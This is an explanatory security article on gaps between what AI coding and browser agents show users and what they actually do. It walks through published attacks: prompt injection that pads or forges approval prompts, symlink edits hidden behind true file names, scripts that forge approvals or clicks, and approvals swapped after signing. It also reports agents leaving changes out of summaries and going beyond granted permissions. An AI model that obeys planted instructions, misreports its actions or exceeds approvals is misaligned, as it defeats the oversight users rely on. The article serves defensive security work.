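# Gaps between what an AI system displays and what it does, as a security weakness

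## How an AI agent's actions reach the user's screen

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses again, until it has nothing left to do. Agents now edit software, answer email, make purchases and run commands on their users' computers. The people who supervise them usually see a display rather than the actions themselves. The display may be a request for permission, a list of the steps so far, a closing summary, a passage of reasoning or a statement of how confident the model is.

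A *display gap* is a difference between what an AI system shows a person and what it did, will do or internally represents. Some display gaps are harmless, but others matter because the person supervising the agent relies on the screen to decide whether to allow, stop or repeat its work. An attacker who can make the screen wrong, or who knows where it is already wrong, may not need to compromise any other part of the system.

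### One edit, step by step

A language model only produces text. To open a file or send a message, it depends on a *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that carries out the model's requests and draws the user interface. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, treats the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it.

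Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise the session timeout in a settings file from 30 minutes to 60. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles such a request, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles a long text for the model: standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and, at the end, the user's sentence. The model returns a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to do something. It would probably begin by requesting the contents of the settings file. The harness fetches them, adds them to the text and sends the whole text back to the model, which then requests an edit.

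Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Claude models, lists three fields in an edit request: the file path, the old text and the new text. The harness checks the request against its permission rules. If no rule determines whether to allow the request, the harness pauses and shows an *approval prompt*, which asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action before it runs. Once the user allows the edit, the harness replaces the text in the file and passes the result to the model. The model has no more tool calls to make, so it replies in ordinary text that it has raised the session timeout to 60 minutes. A reply without a tool call ends the loop and returns control to the user.

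This job took two tool calls, but Bolin points out that an agent can make hundreds in a single turn. The turn still ends with one message to the user, even though a coding agent's main product is often the files it has changed. A user who reads only that message may see a few lines about several hundred operations.

### Four accounts of the same edit

By the end there are four accounts of what happened to the settings file: the approval prompt, the trace, the final report, and the file itself. The *trace* is the step-by-step record of the agent's tool calls and their results. The *final report* is the agent's own account of what it did.

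The harness displays the approval prompt, but the model supplies most of the words. This hardly matters for an edit, because the fields the model fills in are the edit itself. It matters more for a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. In Anthropic's format, the model writes both the command and a description of it, and the description has no effect on what runs. The company's sample code prints both without comparing them, and some shorter samples in the guide print only the name of the tool. Those shorter samples are sketches, and whoever builds the application decides what the real screen shows, so two products on the same model may give their users very different amounts of information to judge by.

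The application can also change an action after the user approves it. Anthropic offers this as a feature that lets the developer's code redirect an approved command into a sandbox, a fenced-off area where it can do less damage. The model receives the result but isn't told about the change. The redirection is a sensible safety measure, but it also means that the user can approve one command while the computer runs another, and that the model's later description may fit only the command it requested.

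The harness also writes the trace, without relying on the model to describe its own actions, so the trace is usually the best account on the screen. But it records only requests and replies. If a tool returns "done" after doing nothing, the trace contains "done". If a shell command starts a script, the trace contains the command and whatever the script printed, which may not include the files the script read or changed. The user may not see the trace at all, because Anthropic lets developers choose whether to show the agent's progress or only the final result.

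The model writes the final report from the conversation up to that point, without checking the disk, by the same process that produces all its other text. In a worked example from Anthropic, an agent runs a set of tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and finishes with the sentence "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The harness then copies this sentence into a result record, together with the cost of the run. The sentence is true in this case, but the harness would have copied a false one in the same way. The record also has a status field, which shows how the loop ended (for example, normally or at a spending limit), not whether the tests pass.

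The model can take in only so much text at once. When a long conversation nears that limit, the harness *compacts* it, replacing older messages with something shorter, so the model no longer works from the whole conversation. Bolin describes this for Codex. Anthropic does the same and warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. A main agent can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which return only their final response. Its report on their work is therefore based on their own accounts of it.

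Nobody writes a description of the changed file, so a person has to open it or compare it with an earlier copy to find out what it now contains.

In most runs the four accounts agree because everything worked, but the system doesn't guarantee that they will. The approval prompt comes from a proposal, the trace from the traffic between the harness and the tools, the final report from whatever text was in the model's context, and the state of the file from the code that ran. No component in the basic loop checks one against another. The loop runs without such a check, but a developer can add one because Anthropic supports hooks, small programs that run at set points such as before or after a tool call.

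### Gaps that exist before any attacker arrives

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps snapshots of the files it edits so that the user can restore an earlier state. According to Anthropic, the snapshots cover changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. If the agent in the example had raised the timeout with a shell command, the file would contain the same new number, but the rewind menu would have no record of the change. When the software has captured no edits since a given point, the menu offers to restore the conversation but not the code. A user could reasonably conclude that the code had not changed. The snapshots also omit most edits by subagents.

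Anthropic lists the limits openly and tells users to keep a proper version history with other software. Nobody designed these limits to deceive users, but an attacker can learn from the same list which kind of change leaves the least trace.

Tools from outside servers create further gaps. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard that lets agents discover and call these tools. To have an agent check the weather or search a company's documents, a user connects it to an MCP server, which provides a list of tools and a description of each. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A server can also change its list of tools partway through a conversation.

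Whether the user gets an approval prompt for an outside tool can depend on what the tool's author has declared. OpenAI's Codex seeks approval for tools declared to have side effects, and always requires it for those declared destructive. This rule is reasonable when the declarations are honest, but it relies partly on information from the party whose action may need approval.

### Gaps that an attacker creates

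The usual way to create a display gap is *prompt injection*, which means planting text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attack works because instructions, files, web pages and tool results all reach the model as text. A Frontier Model Forum brief traces it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The brief distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, in which the text is in a web page, a document or a tool's output. Indirect injection is the important kind for display gaps because it deceives the user. In the brief's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that lead the user's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

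In the settings example, suppose the agent consults a notes file to find the right setting, and an attacker has planted text there telling it to make a second change and leave that change out of its summary. If the model complies, the settings file will contain two changes and the trace will contain two edits, but the final report will mention only one, even though the attacker never touched the user interface. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that an approval prompt is vulnerable to the same attack if it relies on the agent's own summary. MCP gives attackers more ways to plant instructions, because anything a tool returns goes into the text the model works from. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers a compromised tool both malicious code and a channel for prompt injection.

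Security engineers use the term *attack surface* for all the points at which an outsider can influence a system or take advantage of it. A forged summary is part of the attack surface and so, less obviously, is an incomplete rewind menu, because both can give an attacker an action that the supervisor did not notice or understand. This is true even if the incomplete menu is also a usability defect or the user relied on it too much. If anything, the incomplete menu is easier to exploit, since the attacker needs only to know about the gap and does not have to control the display. The gap is also probably the same on every machine that runs the same version of the product.

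The two kinds also need different fixes. Even a perfect filter for planted instructions would leave the rewind menu incomplete, and completing the menu would not prevent a dishonest final report. An attacker can also combine the two, since planted text only has to steer the agent towards a shell command whose effects the existing gap hides. Not all developers accept that this is a security matter. Weng notes that the vendors told about forged approval prompts classed the attack as outside their threat models, the lists of dangers they undertake to defend against. The Frontier Model Forum, however, worries that approval steps may create an "illusion of oversight" when people ignore them or click through.

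### The same problem in older systems

Digital signatures had this problem long before AI agents existed. A digital signature is calculated from the bits of a document, but the signer looks at a picture of those bits on a screen. The requirement that the two match is called "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call that phrase "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits, only one of their possible representations. For instance, a contract that contains a small program might show one price on the seller's computer and another on the buyer's, with a valid signature on both. Good cryptography does not prevent this. Josang and Alfayyadh, in *Robust WYSIWYS*, write that a signature's security also depends on the integrity of the machine that runs the signing software, and that people may have strong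 financial reasons to tamper with it.

Banks and the makers of hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency account, responded by moving the display of payment details off the computer. In the design Weng describes, a secure chip sends the details straight to a trusted screen, so malicious software on the computer cannot alter them. Weng bases a formal property for agent approvals on this precedent but sees two obstacles to copying it directly. First, a wallet's screen is separate from the suspect computer, whereas an attacker may control the component that writes an agent's summary. Second, a payment is easy to read once decoded, but a shell command may be disguised or may start a program whose contents the command does not show.

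The idea of a *trusted path* comes from operating systems. It is a channel between the person and the trusted core of the system that no other program can imitate or intercept. On Windows, for example, the operating system handles Ctrl+Alt+Delete itself, so an ordinary program cannot catch it and put up a fake password screen. A trusted path establishes that the picture of the document came from the right place and that a person, not a program, gave the answer. An accurate picture alone cannot establish either. In Weng's version for agents, the approval has to travel over a channel that the agent cannot display anything on, cover up, or answer by itself. This is hardest to arrange in a plain text terminal on a shared machine and easiest when the approval takes place somewhere else, such as on a second device.

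The general fault has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of the mistakes that make software and hardware insecure. MITRE's *CWE-451*, which dates from 2006, covers user interfaces that fail to represent critical information properly, so that someone can obscure or fake the information or its source. It lists several forms:

- an indicator that gives the wrong state;
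- one element laid over another;
- a misleading icon or colour;
- an indicator that lags behind a change of state;
- important text cut off or pushed out of view;
- parts of the screen that are hard to tell apart, including letters from different alphabets that look alike.

Most of the recorded cases come from web browsers and chat programs. One closely resembles an agent's approval prompt. An application asked the user for permission to open a file, and its dialog showed the file's name with certain invisible control characters removed. The application used the name with those characters still in it, so the user could grant access to a different file from the one shown.

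These categories fit approval prompts and traces reasonably well, since ordinary software renders both. They fit the final report less well, because a false report can appear in full, in the right place and in legible type. The closest category is an indicator that shows the wrong state. MITRE also lists the entry under human factors in industrial control systems, where such faults have a long history.

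The best-known case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* recounts how a relief valve opened correctly to let off excess pressure but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed. The panel light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, which was the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted.

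The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. The drain pipe beyond it was far hotter than it should have been with the valve shut, but they knew the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, so they attributed the reading to the leak and to leftover heat. Their main concern was the water level around the core, but according to the NRC, no instrument measured it. They inferred it from the level in a neighbouring tank, which stayed high while the core ran dry.

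No attacker was involved. The light worked as designed, and it would have been correct whenever the valve moved as commanded. Among the changes that followed, the NRC's *Task II.D* called for all operating licence holders and applicants to show the actual position of these valves in their control rooms.

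## Approval prompts that misdescribe the action

An approval prompt is meant to appear before the action, unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, so a person who understands it can still prevent the harm. This only works if the prompt describes the action accurately, which it can fail to do in two main ways. If the agent writes the description, an attacker can influence the wording by planting text in what the agent reads. If the harness fills in the details, the prompt may be true but incomplete, such as when it shows a file's name but not the location that name resolves to.

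Developers rely heavily on approval prompts. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* points out that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends human approval as a remedy for both prompt injection and agents with too much power. An attacker who controls what the approval prompt shows has bypassed that safeguard.

### Wording that an attacker supplies

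In August 2025, researchers at Checkmarx, a software-security company, sent Anthropic two reports about Claude Code. Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* describes both. The first report covered an old kind of bug. The researchers hid a command in the name of a file in a project folder, then had Claude Code check the status of every file. The agent pasted the name into a shell command without marking where the name began and ended, so the computer ran the hidden command as well. Anthropic's automated reply closed the report because Claude Code had displayed a confirmation prompt before running the command, giving the user a chance to refuse. The company said it would be very interested in an attack that needed no prompt.

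To show how little protection the prompt gave, the researchers used a shortcut recommended in Anthropic's guide to good practice, in which Claude Code reads a GitHub issue and proposes a fix. A GitHub issue is a bug report attached to a software project, and strangers can usually file one on a public project. The researchers' issue included instructions for the agent to run a command and add a long passage of text after it. The command only opened the Windows calculator, a standard harmless substitute for a malicious command.

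Claude Code then asked for permission, as it should, and the first line of the prompt showed the command. But the attached text was so long that it pushed that line off the top of the terminal window, so the user saw only harmless prose and a question about whether to proceed. When the researchers made the window taller, the command reappeared. MITRE's catalogue includes this fault, in which important text is pushed out of sight, but here the attacker chose how far to push it.

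In a more persuasive version, the padding was a fake security report describing a critical flaw in the user's own application, with an offer to insert safe code. A user who pressed Enter believed they were approving a repair. Another demonstration moved the harmful part out of the prompt. The researchers asked Claude Code to install a software package whose installation script tried to give an attacker remote control of the machine. Reading the installation command in full would not have shown the user what the script did. The attack failed only because the test computer lacked a networking program that the script needed.

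Checkmarx reports that the trick worked on every developer who tried it, all of whom had agreed to take part. It does not say how many there were, how it chose them or what they knew beforehand. The result shows that professional developers can miss the command, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would. The company also warns that the attack does not work on every run because a model's output varies, though an attacker can make up for this by filing the same issue on many projects.

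The later Checkmarx article describes other parts of the dialog that an attacker can change. Claude Code prints a one-line summary of what the agent is trying to do, and planted text can alter it. An attacker can also put harmless text both before and after the command, so a user who scrolls to the top sees something harmless and may stop there.

Formatting matters as well. In the researchers' terminal, only a thin border separated Claude Code's permission dialog from the rest of the conversation, so a long command made mostly of ordinary sentences was easy to mistake for the agent's explanation. Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for the code editor VS Code, drew a much clearer box but failed to neutralise Markdown, a simple code for headings, links and other formatting. In the test, the dialog showed the command correctly as plain code until the user approved or skipped it, then displayed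 the same text as formatted page elements.

By then the user had already answered, and Checkmarx agrees that this behaviour added no risk to the approval. It is concerned about a product that applies the formatting before the user answers. In such a product, planted text could close the box containing the real command, fill the screen with explanation and open a second box around a harmless command. The researchers guess that such an agent exists or will exist, but they did not demonstrate one, and in their Copilot test they typed the text in directly instead of planting it in outside material.

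Neither vendor accepted the findings as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's staff replied to the second report that the user still had to choose "Yes", and that users are responsible for reviewing prompts carefully, "including scrolling up to see the entire prompt". Microsoft received its report on October 15, 2025 and closed it on November 4 without a fix. It said the behaviour required several actions that users don't take by default, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run, but it passed the observation to its engineers as something to make clearer.

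Checkmarx called Anthropic's position consistent and said it could see the point. It compared the attack to phishing, where a careful reader can also spot the lie, except that most people have heard of phishing. Anthropic's answer has some merit, because the command was in the prompt and a user who read all of it could have refused. But the attacker decides how much there is to read, and someone who answers dozens of prompts a day may skim even the short ones, a habit known as approval fatigue.

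Two of the fixes Checkmarx suggests would help without asking more of the user. The software could limit the dialog's length, and it could write the summary from the finished command rather than from whatever led up to it. Checkmarx warns against relying on a second language model to vet the prompts, since planted text can mislead that model too. It thinks a sandbox might be the best protection but doubts that a coding agent confined tightly enough to be safe would still be useful.

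### A true name for the wrong file

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described an attack on six coding assistants in which the user could carefully read the entire approval prompt, find nothing false in it and still approve the wrong action.

The attack uses a *symbolic link*, a folder entry that looks like a file but redirects to a file somewhere else. Programs that open the link normally open the other file without any warning. This has caused security holes since the early days of Unix, because a program can check the link's name without checking the file it is about to change.

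Suppose an attacker publishes a software project containing what looks like a settings file. The file is really a link to the file on the user's own computer that lists which digital keys can log in without a password. The setup instructions require adding a specific line to the settings file. A user downloads the project and asks an agent to set it up. The agent follows the instructions and adds the line, which is the attacker's key. The attacker can then log in to the user's computer.

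Planted text still steers the agent here, but it doesn't have to influence the wording of the approval prompt. The harness correctly fills in the name of one file, but the action will change a different one.

The security company Wiz tested Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Windsurf. All six followed such links out of the project folder, but they differed in what they showed the user and when.

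Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked before writing. Cursor showed the proposed change under the link's name, and when the user clicked to accept, it wrote to the file behind the link. Antigravity's permission dialog also gave the link's name. Claude Code asked, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" In its case, though, the model's reasoning had already recognised that this was no ordinary settings file. Wiz quotes one passage that identifies it as a configuration file for the user's shell and another that identifies it as a symbolic link to Claude's own settings. (Wiz attributes the first of these, word for word, to Augment as well, so one attribution may be a slip.)

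The model had produced the warning the user needed, but the approval prompt left it out. The harness could have looked up the link's destination itself, a routine operation, and printed it. This would not have required a better model or new information.

Amazon Q and Windsurf edited the file before asking the user. Amazon Q's reasoning also identified the link, but the agent made the edit anyway and then offered an "Undo" button. Windsurf showed "Accept" and "Reject" buttons when the change was already on the disk. This order is quick and harmless for most edits, because the user can review the new text and discard it, but a login key works as soon as it is in the file. Windsurf's labels made the problem worse, because "Accept" suggests that the change has yet to take effect. A user who read the change, understood the danger and clicked "Reject" would have done so after the key was already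 active.

Augment displayed no approval prompt. The researchers linked a file in a project to a file of fake credentials elsewhere on the computer, then asked Augment whether the project contained any Amazon cloud keys. Augment followed the link, exposed the contents in the chat, and wrongly reported that the project had a key written into it, although the credentials were stored outside the project. Augment also followed links and wrote, without asking, to the list of login keys and to the file of commands that a shell runs when it starts. It noted in the chat what kind of file the second one was before writing to it.

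Wiz reported the problem to each vendor between February and March 2026 and published on July 8. By then the position was as follows.

| Tool | When the user could object | Vendor's response | Fix by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Before the write, under the link's name | Treated it as a vulnerability | Yes, in version 3.0 (June 5) |
| Google Antigravity | Before the write, under the link's name | Treated it as a vulnerability | Yes (May 22) |
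| Amazon Q Developer | After the write | Treated it as a vulnerability | Yes, through an update that most users receive automatically (May 27) |
| Claude Code | Before the write, under the link's name | Rejected the report | Recent versions warn the user; the two companies' accounts of when this began don't fit together |
| Augment | Never | Acknowledged the report and promised an update | None announced |
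| Windsurf | After the write | Acknowledged the report on June 23 | None announced |

The three companies that fixed the flaw each took about three months. Wiz recommends that a tool find the real destination before it shows the prompt, warn the user plainly when that destination is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. The first recommendation is a small instance of trusted rendering, in which the display is generated from the action itself rather than from a label attached to it.

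### Whose responsibility a misleading prompt is

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report within a day. It reasoned that the user in Wiz's scenario must confirm that they trust the folder when they start Claude Code there, and then also approves the edit. Anthropic considered an attack through a malicious link in the folder to be outside Claude Code's threat model once the user has given both confirmations.

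There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. A software project can contain build scripts and other programs that run with the user's full permissions as soon as the user tries it out. Anyone who trusts a hostile project is at risk with or without an AI agent, and a toolmaker can't promise to make hostile code safe. Microsoft assumed much the same in its reply to Checkmarx.

Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. If a prompt names a local settings file but the edit will go to the list of login keys, the person's consent is "formally present but substantively empty". The company says it doesn't have the definitive answer to whether tools should protect people from deceptive projects. It notes that most of the vendors chose to treat the matter as a vulnerability and fix it, although its own table shows that only three of the six had finished.

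On the narrower question of the prompt, Wiz has the better argument. Even after a user trusts a folder, Claude Code asks them to approve individual edits, in case the agent is mistaken or the trust is misplaced. The prompt can't serve that purpose if it omits the one detail that would reveal the mistake. Trusting a folder also ordinarily means trusting what is in it, and the link leads outside the folder. Reading the whole prompt, as Anthropic advised in its reply to Checkmarx, doesn't reveal a detail the prompt omits.

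Anthropic's product has moved towards what Wiz asked for. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. It first reported that Anthropic had declined to say whether the change was related to Wiz's findings. On July 7, the day before publication, Anthropic said that this refusal had been an automatic reply. It said the warning came from an internal review and had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz sent its report.

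That doesn't quite fit Wiz's table, which lists version 2.1.42 as affected, though Anthropic says an earlier release contained the warning. The warning may have existed but not appeared in the case Wiz tried, or one of the version numbers may be wrong. Wiz prints both accounts without reconciling them. If Anthropic's dates are right, its engineers had already decided that the prompt should show more by the time its reviewers told Wiz the omission was out of scope. The two decisions are compatible, since companies often strengthen a product against dangers they don't promise to prevent.

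### Approvals that the user never gave

Anthropic had twice told Checkmarx that it would change its mind if shown an attack that ran without the user's consent. Several such attacks appeared in 2026, in products that connect Claude to a web browser. The wording of the approval prompt hardly mattered in these attacks, because a program could answer the prompt.

Claude for Chrome (also called Claude in Chrome) is a browser extension that lets Claude read pages and click on things for the user. It accepts some instructions from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. In April 2026 the browser-security company LayerX found that the extension checked which site a message came from but not which program had sent it. Any other extension in the same browser, even one with no special permissions, could therefore run a script on claude.ai and send instructions that seemed to come from the site. LayerX called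 the flaw ClaudeBleed.

Claude still asked for confirmation before doing anything sensitive, such as sending an email, but the script repeatedly sent a short message of assent until Claude went ahead. This worked even when Claude had asked for a more specific answer. LayerX concluded that the extension did not firmly tie an approval to a particular action and accepted anything resembling a "yes". In demonstrations, LayerX's researchers sent email in the user's name, took source code from a private project, and had Claude summarise the last five messages in an inbox, send the summary to an outsider and delete the evidence.

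Some requests still failed, including one to share a company's files with an outsider. So the script changed the label of the "Share" button to "Request feedback" on the page Claude was viewing, and told Claude to click it. Claude clicked it and shared the file. The attacker had falsified the display for the model rather than for the user.

Anthropic answered the next day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. The May 6 update left that part in place but added approval requests in Claude's side panel, which the browser keeps separate from the web page so that another extension can't press the buttons there. This is an improvement and a partial version of the trusted path described earlier. But the extension also has a mode called "Act without asking", which shows no such requests, and LayerX found that a hostile extension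 could open a second panel that behaved as if it were in that mode, even if the user had chosen to be asked.

A related flaw became public in July. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings of Manifold Security, another security company, and checked them against the extension's code. By then Anthropic had restricted outside scripts to nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Clicking a particular button on claude.ai starts a task. Browsers record whether a person or a script made each click, but the extension didn't check that record, so a script could create the button, click it and start the task.

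This forged click fakes a request from the user, which makes it weaker than the forged confirmations in LayerX's attack. In the default mode, the user still has to click an approval box before Claude reads anything, while in "Act without asking" mode the task simply runs. Manifold's severity scores reflect this difference, at 7.7 out of 10 for the default mode and 9.6 for the other. Even in the default mode, the approval box protects the user less than it seems to. It may accurately describe Claude's request to read the user's email, but unless it also shows that another extension started the task, the user could easily mistake it for part of something they had asked for.

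Manifold found a second weakness in how the side panel opens. The panel takes its permission mode from its own address, and one setting in that address makes it skip every check. A red banner warns the user that Claude can act freely, but it appears only after the session has started. Only the extension can currently construct such an address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit this one. Anthropic closed the report as informative, on the grounds that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

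Manifold reported both problems to Anthropic on May 21. Anthropic closed the report about forged clicks because an existing one, for ClaudeBleed, already covered the underlying fault and "remains open pending a complete fix". According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's internal report was marked as resolved before June 9, yet version 1.0.80, released on July 7, contained the same code as the version Manifold had first examined. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that Manifold researcher Ax Sharma believes one extra line would be enough to reject fake clicks. There was no patch by July 14. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advised people to turn off "Act without asking", remove extensions they didn't fully trust and remember that the product was still in beta. The product left beta in late August, according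 to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), and no later report appears to confirm that Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

The clearest case of a forged approval came in November and involved Dispatch, a feature that lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, the security researcher Weizman showed that Dispatch also accepted instructions from any signed-in session on claude.ai. A browser extension that could control that website could therefore give orders to the desktop agent as if it were the user.

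Weizman's script sent four messages asking Claude to install a software package. Claude first raised doubts about the unfamiliar package, which a follow-up written as if by the user overcame. Claude Desktop also asked for permission, but its prompts appeared on the web page that the extension controlled. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second, so nobody had to be at the screen. The package opened the calculator, but with the same access it could have stolen files or installed a back door.

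Those prompts may have described the installation accurately, but they failed because Anthropic had put them where the program making the request could also answer them. By contrast, its May update to the browser extension had moved approvals into a panel that web pages can't interact with.

Anthropic accepted this report as valid, consistent with the position it had taken with Checkmarx, but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. In October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November the feature's help page listed Dispatch as closed to new users but still available to some existing subscribers for now, and Weizman said that the flaw was still exploitable. The researchers know of no real attacks. They ran their test with the browser and the desktop agent on one computer. They also describe, but do not demonstrate,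 an attack that starts in a home browser and reaches a work laptop sharing the same Claude account. Weizman says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but has not yet published a test of either.

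## Approvals that cover more than the person saw

A person can still authorise something they never saw after reading an accurate approval prompt that shows the action, amount and recipient, with nothing off-screen, and clicking "Allow". The harness may run a different call from the one on the screen, or it may run the right call, which then starts other code. A series of calls may also do what the person had forbidden, even if each call is harmless on its own.

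### When a different call runs

Many companies let one employee prepare a payment and require another to approve it. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) tested whether agent software enforces this rule. On Agno AgentOS, a server for running agents, a low-level user requested a mock transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor. An administrator saw and approved exactly that request. When the user resumed the paused run, they kept the original request's identifier but changed the transfer to 2,000 units and a different destination, and AgentOS made the larger transfer.

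AgentOS checked that no approval was still outstanding and that the identifier matched, but it never compared the new amount and recipient with the approved ones. AgentOS blocked the larger transfer when the same user tried to make it directly, so the user needed the administrator's approval to get it through.

AgentOS lacked *binding*, which means tying an approval to one exact action so that no other action can run under it. Kumar's rule requires the software to reconstruct the complete action just before running it, compare it with what the person approved, and refuse or ask again if they differ in any way that matters. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, already does this for ordinary approvals. When Kumar altered a saved request after its approval, the toolkit refused to run it in all six trials. A similar swap worked on 12 versions of LangGraph's agent server, but only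 under settings that let someone other than the approver edit a pending request.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten toolkits and agent products and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed. One rejected mismatched confirmations but not changes to its stored data. In the other four, something other than the approver's decision could change what ran. Agno's flaw remained in version 3.1.3, the latest release measured. In five mechanisms, one approval could also let the same action run twice if someone restored an earlier saved state. Developers can add the missing checks themselves, so the results describe the default behaviour rather than every product built on these toolkits.

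Neither study ran Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tried to examine such coding agents but obtained results only for Claude Code. Cursor offered no suitable way to observe approvals. Codex, in the mode that runs from scripts, never triggered the monitoring program Wang had installed. Wang suspects that this mode has no approval step for individual calls but could not confirm it.

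Wang's tests involve no attacker. Wang gave Claude Code a permission in advance through a settings file, assigned it an ordinary task, and recorded whether its work went beyond the permission without a new prompt. Wang defines six classes of failure and tests one of them in two ways.

| Class | What counted as a failure | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A subagent ran a script that the settings allowed the main agent to run | 18 of 19 |
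| Temporal | A saved permission, standing in for one from an earlier session, still worked | 20 of 20 |
| Tool (different tool) | The agent reached the network through the shell when it had permission only for a web-fetching tool | 0 of 19 |
| Tool (same name) | The name of an allowed program led to a different program | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An allowed command to save some changes also saved others | 9 of 20 |
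| Scope | An allowed test command read a file that the permission did not mention | 20 of 20 |
| Semantic | The agent's description of a command left out the file it touched | 2 of 20 |

These rates depend heavily on what Wang counts as going beyond a permission. Claude Code's settings don't fully define this, so Wang wrote a policy under which a permission belongs to one agent in one session unless the settings extend it. Many users would disagree with that policy. Someone who clicks "always allow" presumably expects the rule to still apply the next day, and in the delegation test the task instructions required the main agent to hand the script to a subagent. No person approved anything during the runs, and summaries of earlier sessions leaked into every run. The rates measure what Claude Code's permission matching lets through in these set-ups, not how often users get something they didn't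 want.

Wang built a check that compares a call's agent, session, tool and scope with the original permission, then replayed the recorded runs through it. The check stopped all 18 delegation cases and all 20 temporal ones, but only one of the nine argument cases and none of the 20 scope cases. In the delegation and temporal tests, the call differs from the permission because it comes from a different agent or session. In the scope test and nearly all of the argument cases, the call is exactly what the settings allow, and only its effects are wider.

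Wang describes all this as a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains where the name comes from. A company called Tymshare rented out computer time. Its compiler, which turned source code into programs a computer could run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

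The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it could not indicate to the operating system whose authority it was using. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it, so a program cannot apply that permission to another file. Binding an approval to one action follows the same principle.

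The harness is the deputy in Wang's comparison. It acts with the user's authority and, because it doesn't check, exercises more of it than the user granted. The comparison is loose for Wang's own tests, where nobody gets to use authority they lack. It fits Kumar's LangGraph test much better, because the person who swapped the transfer had no right to make it, and the server carried it out with the approver's identity and permissions.

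More detail in the prompt would not have helped Kumar's administrator, who had already seen the correct amount and recipient. The swap happened afterwards, when only software could have detected it. More detail would not help when a subagent reuses a permission either, because no new prompt appears.

### When the approved command starts other code

Wang's argument test involves Git, a program that records versions of a software project. The settings allowed one exact command, which commits (saves) the changes a developer has selected. The project also contained a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and this one selected every changed file. In eight of the nine affected runs, the agent issued the command exactly as allowed, but the commit still included edits to a file of rough notes that nobody had selected.

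In ten other runs, the agent tried to commit only the file it had been working on. Claude Code blocked this narrower, safer command because its text did not match the permission, yet it allowed the one that included the notes in the commit.

In the same-name tool test, the settings let the agent use a standard program for reading files, but Wang had arranged for the computer to run a different program with the same name, which also changed a configuration file. In one run, the model reasoned that it should not use permission to read as a way to write and decided to write nothing, but its earlier read had already changed the file.

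Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, study these *transitive effects*, the effects of whatever an approved command sets in motion. Their title resembles Wang's, but their definition is narrower. It covers only cases in which the approval record identifies the command correctly and omits a kind of effect. They distinguish six kinds:

- starting a process;
- changing a file;
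- changing the session's environment settings;
- using the network;
- using a container, which is a sealed-off software environment;
- using a tool through MCP.

A record has a *coverage gap* if the run has a kind of effect that the record doesn't list. Listing extra kinds of effects doesn't create a gap. A gap is an authorization failure only if the missing effect would have changed the approval decision under a policy fixed beforehand.

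The researchers compared 111 approval records, 11 of them from real public projects, with evidence of what then ran. They repeated the comparison, each time adding information that was available before the run.

| Information used | Records with a gap (of 111) | Real-project records with a gap (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| The approval record alone | 40 | 10 |
| Also, what commands of this type generally do | 17 | 2 |
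| Also, the project's own scripts and configuration | 13 | 0 |

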